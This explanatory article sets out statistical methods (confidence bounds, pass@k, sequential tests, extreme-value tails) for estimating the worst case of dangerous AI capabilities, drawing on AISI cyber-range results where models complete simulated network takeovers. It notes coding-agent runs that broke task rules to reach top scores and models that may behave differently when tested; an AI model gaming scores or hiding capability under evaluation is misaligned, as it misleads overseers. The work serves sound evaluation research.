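# Estimating the worst case of a dangerous AI capability from scattered test results

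## Scattered test results and what "worst case" means

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help. Developers and governments use these tests to decide whether to release a system and what safeguards it needs. Evaluators commonly summarise the results as an average. But the same system, given the same task and settings, may fail early on one attempt and complete the task on the next, and the harm comes from the successful attempt. Estimating the worst case means working out, from a limited number of scattered results, how far the system could get on its rare best attempts and how often those attempts would occur.

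The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published results of this kind for a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The simulation is a cyber range, which AISI describes as an expert-built network of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain of attack. The chain has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

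A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The three complete runs pulled up the April average of 22 steps. They account for 96 of the 220 steps across all ten runs, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. On those seven, Mythos Preview looked only a little stronger than Opus 4.6, and anyone who had watched a single run would probably have seen one of them.

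### Why identical runs differ

A run is one complete attempt by the system at a test task. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should make every run the same.

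Repeating the same test can give a different result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of three models on 500 programming problems, with ten repeats of each configuration. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst and best repeat. The variation persisted at temperature 0, because rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests slightly alter the computed probabilities. These figures understate the variation on any one problem, because good luck on some of the 500 problems cancels bad luck on others. A single long attack simulation doesn't have this averaging effect.

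The runs diverged early, typically within the first 1% of their length. In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. One run then began a sentence about searching for the relevant code, and the other began one about checking the source. The first run looked inside a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

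Such differences compound on a long task because later steps depend on earlier ones. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office workflows, most of which took more than 100 actions across several business applications. In one workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a client as a person instead of a company. It then attached every invoice and payment to the wrong record, so an error on a check worth 1 point lost it 10 of the 33 points. The best model in the study earned 43.9% of the available partial credit but finished only 3.8% of the tasks.

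That gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. Shi and colleagues point out that a system that passes each of 12 checkpoints with probability 0.95, independently, passes them all with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%. For a chain of 32 steps, a reliability of 81% per step gives a complete run about once in a thousand attempts, while 96% gives 27% and 98% gives 52%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often go back and retry. Still, a moderate gain in reliability per step can turn a system that almost never finishes into one that often does.

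Scatter is the spread of results among runs under nominally identical conditions. How much of it is due to chance rather than some other cause varies from test to test.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Someone who asks for the worst case may mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be nearly useless for the others.

"Worst case" can mean **the best of many attempts under fixed conditions**. Someone runs the system repeatedly with the same model, prompt, tools and budget as in the test. The relevant quantity is the success probability p, the chance that a single run under stated conditions achieves the dangerous result. More runs of the same test give a better estimate of p.

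**The result under the strongest elicitation.** Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a system's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A determined user need not keep to the tester's settings, and different settings mean a different p. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much one setting matters, namely the number of tokens a model may use per run. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, added 11.7 percentage points on average. Nearly doubling it on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, added 0.3. On The Last Ones, three of the five models tested were still gaining at the limit of 100 million tokens. Feedback mattered too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions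 added 9.3 points when the model got no word on whether its answers were right and 25.2 points when it did. A low score may therefore reflect the set-up, and running the same set-up a thousand more times would not reveal that. (Evaluators call the shortfall the elicitation gap.)

**The capability of a later version.** The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the older one, and in 3 of 10 attempts it also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before. Ten runs apiece leave wide intervals around these figures, but a more recent range shows a clearer difference. Zero Energy simulates a better-defended company network and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes, contains no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI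 models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which covered AISI's results in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on it every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The older model's results had no scatter and gave no warning of the newer models' success, which only testing the newer models could have shown.

### The chance of at least one success

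For repeated attempts under fixed conditions there is an exact formula. If a run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A test of twenty runs would very likely miss that capability, since the chance of seeing even one success is about 2%.

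| Success probability p | 20 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Large values of N are plausible. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand runs at that price would cost about $168,000.

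Evaluators have a standard measure built on the same idea. It is called pass@k, and it is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues, who credit it to a 2021 paper by Chen, give the usual way to estimate it from m runs of which c succeeded. For one task it is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. For Mythos Preview's April result, with m = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 71% and pass@5 is 92%.

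The formula for repeated attempts holds for a single task with one success probability p, not for an average over tasks. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% across 500 problems. Using 0.344 as p gives an 88% chance of success within five tries, but the measured pass@5 was 52.9%. It was lower because the model solved some problems almost always and others almost never, and retries add little to either kind.

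For dangerous capabilities, pass@k is a better summary than the average because an attacker can discard the failures and keep the success. Two runs of 22 steps have the same average as one of 12 and one of 32, but only the second pair includes a completed attack. The reliability literature uses the opposite terms, because it considers users who want the system to work. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k the "optimistic bound" and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, the "pessimistic bound". When success is harmful, the optimistic bound is the more worrying one. Some evaluators already report both kinds of figure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates for a suite of long attack scenarios and, for a set of shorter cyber challenges, how many the model solved at least once (20 of 22).

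One serious objection to a large k is that it assumes failures have no consequences for the attacker. That is true on The Last Ones, because the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, but a real security team might notice the first clumsy attempt and block the rest. Against such a team the relevant k could be very small, and a pass@k computed for hundreds of attempts would overstate the danger.

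### Twenty invented runs

Suppose that a model attempts a 32-step attack twenty times. The following numbers are invented, and each is the count of steps completed in one run:

3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19, 22, 26

The runs complete a mean of 11.15 of the 32 steps and a median of 9.5. None finishes, and the best completes 26. How likely is a run to complete all 32?

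The measures introduced so far cannot settle it. With no successes in twenty runs, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to 20 and undefined for larger k. Yet all twenty runs would fail 98% of the time if p were 0.001, and 82% of the time if p were 0.01. An attacker with a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and would almost certainly succeed in the second.

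The step counts give more information than the twenty failures alone, and the 26 may be a near miss. But the best results in a batch can also come from runs of a different kind. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a model that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and language model. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding those ten runs lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, compared with 0.7148 for the starting code. A smooth curve fitted to the ordinary runs would have given little reason to expect the top seven scores.

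### False reassurance, false alarm and five views

The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. An estimate gives false reassurance if it places a system below this threshold when the system's rare best runs are above it. It gives a false alarm if it leads the developer to restrict or halt a system that could not do the harm. With the same data, a more cautious rule makes false reassurance rarer but false alarms more common.

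AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was too reassuring. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI now says that the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them. Other features of the test tend to overstate the danger. Help Net Security reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

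Charges of false alarm are also common. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. An uneventful launch is weak evidence about p, because it does not reveal how many people tried to cause a catastrophe, or how hard they tried.

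There are five competing views on how to estimate the worst case from scattered results. Advocates of confidence bounds count runs and successes, then report the highest success probability p still compatible with the count at a stated confidence level, such as 95%. Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it past the best one observed. Engineers who test metal parts for fatigue divide the tested life by a safety factor to allow for weak specimens they never saw, and an evaluator could likewise require a set margin between the measured capability and the danger threshold. Another approach makes the rare success common, for instance by starting runs partway through the attack, and then corrects the estimate for the help given. Finally, some researchers hold that testing cannot set an upper limit, because a run of failures may show only that the testers did not find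 what would have made the system succeed.

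## Confidence bounds that claim only what the trials rule out

Advocates of confidence bounds hold that a set of runs supports only one kind of claim about rare successes, namely which values of the success probability p would have made the observed results unlikely. A tester can work this out without knowing why the runs differ or what shape the tail (the rare, extreme end of the results) has. The method assumes only that p is fixed under the stated conditions and that the runs are independent. In their view, anyone who claims more than the bound allows is adding an assumption about unobserved events that no one can check against the data. The tester can also compute the bound for a result with no successes before the first run, so the developer knows in advance what such a result would allow it to claim.

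### What twenty failures rule out

None of the twenty invented runs completed all 32 steps. If p were 0.2, twenty independent runs would all fail only 1.2% of the time, so the failures are strong evidence against a rate that high. If p were 0.1, they would all fail 12% of the time, which is too often to exclude it. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n straight failures is exactly 5%:

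(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 the bound is 13.9%. The 95% confidence level means that if a tester repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would fall below the true p at most 5% of the time, whatever the true p is. It does not mean that this system's p has a 95% probability of being under 13.9%, because that claim would also require a prior belief about p.

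A system with a p of 13.9% would complete the attack about once in seven runs, and an attacker with ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The twenty failures are too few to rule out such a system, though they don't make it likely.

Medicine has used a shortcut for this calculation since 1983, when James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality from series of keyhole operations. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%. Eypasch and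 colleagues gave the rule for series of more than 30. For twenty runs it gives 15%, which is slightly too high. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found by search that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact figure even for very small n, and it gives 13.8% for twenty runs.

A tester can solve the formula for the number of runs needed to support a chosen claim. The last column of the table shows how many runs the tester would have had to plan to allow for one success.

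| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs needed if none succeeds | Runs needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| p below 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| p below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| p below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Showing that p is ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, showing that p is below 0.001 would cost about $500,000, and showing that it is below 0.0001 about $5 million. An attacker needs far fewer runs to get a rare success than a tester needs to rule one out. At p = 0.001, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts.

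### When some runs succeed

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts in April. The standard exact interval for such a count is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability. For 3 of 10, the limits are 6.7% and 65.2%. The zero-success formula is a special case of the same method. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the Clopper-Pearson upper bound after no successes in n attempts as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted error, here 5%.

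The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, giving an interval of 26% to 88%. These results do not establish that it was more reliable than the older one. If both had the same success probability, the newer checkpoint would get at least 6 of the 9 successes in the twenty runs about 18% of the time. Exact bounds can also show that a success probability is high. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, so its success probability is above 78% with 95% confidence.

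Introductory textbooks usually teach the Wald interval, a simpler one based on the normal distribution. It takes the observed share of successes and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share)/n). For 3 successes in 10 trials it runs from 1.6% to 58.4%, which is too low at both ends. After twenty failures in twenty trials, the observed share is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point p = 0. If the true p is 0.01, this happens about 82% of the time, so an interval with a nominal confidence of 95% would contain the true value only about 18% of the time.

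Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that such errors are more persistent than statisticians had appreciated, and that the usual textbook rules for when the normal approximation is safe "cannot be trusted". For small samples, they recommended the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals over the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval. The Wilson interval for 3 of 10 runs from 11% to 60%, which is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

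The choice between the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds depends on whether the user wants accuracy on average or a guarantee. After twenty failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 11.9%, which would exclude p = 0.12. But a system with p = 0.12 fails twenty times in a row 7.8% of the time, so the bound is too low more often than the stated 5%. Clopper-Pearson keeps its error rate at or below the stated level for every p by being wider than necessary for most values, so it produces more false alarms. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a test whose main purpose is to avoid missing a dangerous capability.

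### Testing for absence

One verified success is enough to show that a model has a capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) argue in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators rarely produce equally rigorous evidence that a model cannot do something at the rates that matter for policy. They propose reversing the usual burden of proof. The tester starts with the hypothesis that the model's success rate p is at or above a safety threshold p0, and concludes that the capability is absent only if the trial results would be improbable under that hypothesis.

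With a threshold of 0.01, twenty failures in twenty runs do not overturn the starting hypothesis, because a system exactly at the threshold would usually fail every run. This is the strongest evidence of absence that twenty runs can give, so the test could not have supported the claim whatever the result.

A test's power is the chance that it clears a system that really is below the threshold. The 299-run test from the table clears a system only if every run fails. A system with p = 0.001, ten times below the threshold, passes 74% of the time, and the developer restricts it needlessly the other 26%. To pass 90% of the time, a system would need a p of about 0.00035, some 28 times below the threshold. Using more runs and permitting one or two successes reduces these false alarms without weakening the protection against false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published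 data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims. The evaluators had reported that a capability was absent, but had run too few trials to establish this at those rates.

A tester might plan 299 runs, see one success, and then continue to 473 runs, where one success is allowed in the table. This gives the system a second chance to pass. For a system with p = 0.01 exactly, the chance of a false clearance rises from 5% to 7.6%. A sequential test avoids this problem because the tester decides in advance how to respond to every possible series of results.

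The usual version is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, whose formula *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* gives. It compares the threshold p0 with a lower rate p1 that the tester would regard as comfortably safe. After n runs with S successes, the score is

S × ln(p1/p0) + (n − S) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

The tester stops and clears the system when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and stops without clearing it when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of clearing a system at p0, and β is the accepted chance of failing to clear one at p1. If p0 is 0.01, p1 is 0.001, α is 5% and β is 10%, each failure adds about 0.009 to the score, each success subtracts 2.3, and the two limits are 2.89 and −2.25. With no successes, the tester clears the system at run 320. One success delays clearance to run 575, but a success in the first six runs ends the test immediately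 without clearance. A fixed plan of comparable strictness needs 473 runs with at most one success, so a series with no successes takes about a third fewer runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. That is useful when each run costs hundreds of dollars, but a threshold ten times lower still requires about ten times as many runs.

**Testing several capabilities.** Suppose a developer tests ten capabilities with 299 runs each, and the model has p = 0.01 on every one. Each test has a 5% chance of a false clearance, so the chance of at least one among the ten is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this setting. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error α by the number of capabilities, while the Simes correction ranks the results and holds only the strongest to the full Bonferroni standard. *Confidence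 intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the Bonferroni version of the rule of three for M categories as ln(M/α)/n. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 0.01, the developer needs 528 clean runs per capability by the exact calculation, instead of 299. Colombi and colleagues warn against counting only the categories with no successes, because the tester would then be using the data to choose the correction, and the bound would no longer hold at its stated confidence.

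The correction matters when each clearance has its own consequences, for example when a developer removes the safeguards for one capability at a time. A developer that releases the model only if all ten capabilities are cleared does not need the correction, because if any capability is at or above the threshold, its own test blocks the release at least 95% of the time.

### "No significant difference" is not a bound

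A trial can find no statistically significant difference between two groups even if the AI system had an effect, so concluding that it had none is a common overstatement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how large an effect such a result can fail to rule out. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

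The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from significant (one-sided p = 0.759). The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

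The trial was too small because very few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete them. They calculate that, at the completion rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, language models multiplied novices' success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is the useful figure for a worst case. The interval would support a claim that these language models fell below a danger threshold of tripled success in this setting, but not a threshold of doubled success. Unlike a plain binomial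 bound, the statistical model requires assumptions about how the tasks and participants resemble one another, and Hong and colleagues chose it only after low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis. They also say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case frontier risk, since language models and users' skill with them are both improving.

The trial also recorded partial progress, where the difference was more consistent. The language-model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The main outcome reflected almost none of this information because finishing was so rare.

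### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Even a tiny test yields a valid upper bound. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's research lab, asks how much a clean result should shift belief about whether a system is safe. The paper's running example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful output from a model. If none succeeds, the zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the success rate.

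Suppose the true rate is either 0.1%, which counts as elevated risk, or 0.05%, which counts as acceptable. A clean result has a 59% chance in the first case and a 77% chance in the second. The ratio of the two is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to only 44%. If the candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability should fall to about 7%. The same clean result is stronger evidence against elevated risk with these higher rates because a 1% rate would probably have produced harm during the trials.

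Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, under a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. For clean results from n independent trials, the odds of elevated risk change by

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the elevated rate and p_s the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the elevated rate falls below roughly 1.4/n. For 520 prompts that limit is about 0.27%. For 100,000, which Kaur treats as the most that anyone could feasibly run, it is about 0.0014%. For the twenty invented runs it is between 6% and 7%, so they say very little about whether p is 1% or 0.5%.

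How far the odds need to move depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These numbers are about three times those in the table of clean runs, because Kaur requires stronger evidence and compares the elevated rate with half that rate instead of with zero. Kaur concludes that existing public test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

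Kaur says that above a certain rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output, and gives a ratio of 1.4 for 520 prompts at a rate of 1%. But at that rate the elevated-risk hypothesis predicts about five harmful outputs, so seeing just one also favours the acceptable hypothesis, though less strongly than seeing none. By Kaur's formulas, a single harmful output counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. One reproduced example is also enough to settle whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, which no number of clean results can do.

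Kaur finds it more efficient to use a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply than to add prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign by that team would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. To measure the 90% figure, however, the team must try its methods on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate against them. The figure would also be too optimistic for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

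Such a campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to those before it. Counting the wrong unit can produce a bound on the wrong quantity. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. The card did not give the number of harmful responses, so nobody outside Anthropic could compute a bound for responses. Prompts written from a common template also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, because a model that refuses one will often refuse the rest.

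The Bayesian paper *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an upper bound chosen for caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. If a planner takes the 13.9% bound from the twenty runs as the system's actual success rate, the forecast for five attempts is a 53% chance of a completed attack, although no one has yet seen one. The paper recommends using a prior that contains all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty. It also argues against supposedly neutral priors, and two of these give different estimates from the twenty runs. After twenty failures, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives an expected p of 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, also used as a neutral choice, gives 2.4%.

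The complaint is fair for later calculations, and a report should never present an upper bound as a best estimate. But with twenty runs, an informative prior would largely determine the answer, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a favourable one. The bound requires no prior, so it is more suitable as a minimum that every report includes.

### Bounds for graded scores

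The same reasoning extends to scores such as steps completed. Samuel Wilks developed the method, which uses the highest observed score as a bound on most future scores. Each run has a 95% chance of scoring at or below the 95th percentile of all possible runs. All n runs do so with probability 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So with 59 runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the highest score is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The 99th percentile requires 299 runs, the same number as a claim that p is below 0.01, because the calculation is the same if a score above the percentile counts as a "success". A tester who distrusts the highest score and uses the second highest needs 93 runs for the 95th percentile and 473 for the 99th. If scores can tie, as counts of whole steps can, the 95% confidence level is a minimum in each case.

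The best score in a set of runs can serve as a tolerance bound, a limit that a stated share of future results will stay within, with stated confidence. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, whereas other tolerance bounds assume a particular one. Twenty runs are too few to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, but they do support the weaker claim, also with 95% confidence, that no more than 13.9% of future runs would exceed the best run's 26 steps.

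The bound on completed attacks was also 13.9%, and it would have been the same if the best run had stopped at step 8, because the method counts only the runs above a line and ignores how close the others came. AISI accepts that clean capability tests can support an argument that a weak system is unable to cause serious harm, but says confidence in this argument should fall as results approach the threshold. Most people would likewise worry more about a system that had reached step 26 than about one that never passed step 8. To express that worry as a number, a tester has to assume something about how scores continue beyond the highest observed.

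## Extreme-value methods that extend the tail

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a dataset, offers a principled way to make that assumption. Its advocates argue that graded results contain information about events no one has yet observed, which an evaluator loses by recording only "pass" or "fail". Hydrologists have worked on the same problem for a century. A town that wants a levee high enough for the worst flood in a thousand years may have ninety years of records that contain no such flood, just as the twenty invented runs contain no completed attack. But the heights of the smaller floods still show how quickly floods become rarer as they get higher. Two theorems limit the ways to extend that pattern to floods beyond the record. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme end of a distribution can take only a few shapes,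 whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

### Block maxima

The first theorem is about block maxima. For example, a hydrologist divides a record of river levels into blocks, usually years, and keeps the highest level in each. Let F(x) be the probability that a single observation is at or below x. If the n observations in a block are independent, the probability that their maximum is at or below x is F(x)^n. This formula is exact but of little use by itself, because no one knows F precisely beyond the data, and raising it to the nth power magnifies any error. With n = 1,000, lowering F(x) from 0.999 to 0.998 reduces the result from 37% to 14%.

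Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett asked in 1928 what happens to the maximum as the blocks get longer, if one shifts and rescales it so that it does not simply drift upwards. They found that if its distribution settles to a limit at all, the limit must belong to one of three families, and Boris Gnedenko later gave a more rigorous proof. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Richard von Mises with the single formula that covers all three, the generalized extreme value distribution:

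H(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution, s sets its spread, and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/s)), the Gumbel distribution. It is named after Emil Gumbel, whose book on extremes grew out of problems such as the highest river flow in a year.

So few distributions are possible because the maximum of several maxima is itself a maximum. The highest flood of a century, for example, is also the highest of ten decade maxima. If the blocks are already long, the distribution for centuries must have the same shape as the one for decades, apart from its location and spread. The limit must therefore keep its shape when raised to a power, as in F(x)^n, and only the distributions in the formula have this property. The central limit theorem is the corresponding result for averages.

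### What the tail index does

The tail index ξ determines the shape of the tail beyond the data. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a ceiling at μ − s/ξ, and the highest values cluster just below it. If ξ is zero, there is no ceiling, but the tail falls exponentially, so each step of a given size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the next record may be far above the last one. Insurance losses often have heavy tails. Smith and Weissman describe 15 years of claims by an oil company in which the largest of 393 claims made up 26% of the total cost.

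Engineers usually express the result as a return level. The T-year return level is the height that the year's highest flood exceeds with probability 1/T, and solving H(x) = 1 − 1/T gives

return level = μ + s × ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ

Smith and Weissman use the annual flood heights at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934, which the meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson had analysed by hand. The highest flood in those 92 years reached 30 feet. The fitted values are μ = 19.68 feet, s = 3.48 feet and tail index ξ = −0.258. They give a 100-year level of about 29 feet, a 1,000-year level of 30.9 feet and an absolute ceiling of 33.2 feet. The 1,000-year level is less than a foot above the highest flood on record almost entirely because the tail index is negative. With the same μ and s but ξ = 0, it would be 43.7 feet. In March 1936, two years after the record ends, the river at Hartford crested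 at 37.6 feet, 4.4 feet above the estimated ceiling.

### Exceedances over a cut-off

The block maxima method keeps only the highest value from each block of data. It suits data with a natural period, such as a year, but it discards useful information when one block contains several extreme values. Test runs have no natural period. Splitting the twenty runs into four groups of five would leave only four values, and a different split could leave different ones.

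The second theorem uses every observation above a high cut-off. An exceedance is a result above the cut-off u, and its excess is the amount by which it does so. Suppose that a light bulb has already burned for u hours. The excess is then its remaining life, and this is the form in which Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, studied the problem. The probability that the excess is at most y, given that there is an exceedance, is

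[F(u + y) − F(u)] / [1 − F(u)]

As u rises, this approaches the generalized Pareto distribution:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or 1 − e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0

where σ is a new scale parameter. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, turned the idea into a method for estimating the probabilities of extremely large future observations. According to Smith and Weissman, Pickands also proved that this theorem holds for exactly the same distributions as the theorem on block maxima, with the same tail index. Balkema and de Haan had proved it for tail indices of zero and above.

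The user of this method needs to estimate only the share of results above the cut-off and the shape of the excesses. The chance that a new result is above some higher value x is the first multiplied by what the second leaves beyond x:

(share above u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

If the excesses over a cut-off u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the excesses over any higher cut-off do too. ξ stays the same and only σ changes. This justifies extending the curve past the highest observation.

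### The twenty runs

With a cut-off of 14 steps, five of the twenty runs are exceedances, at 16, 17, 19, 22 and 26 steps. Their excesses are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, with a mean of 6. Five values are far too few to estimate the tail index, so take the simplest case, ξ = 0, in which σ equals the mean excess. Completing the attack means an excess of 18 steps, and its estimated probability is

0.25 × e^(−18/6) = 0.25 × e^(−3) ≈ 1.2%

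An attacker with a hundred attempts would then have a 71% chance of completing at least one attack. The estimate also depends on near misses. If every run had got only half as far, the best would have reached 13 steps. A cut-off of 7 would then give a mean excess of 3 and a probability of about 0.006%, roughly 200 times lower. The confidence bound would be 13.9% in both cases.

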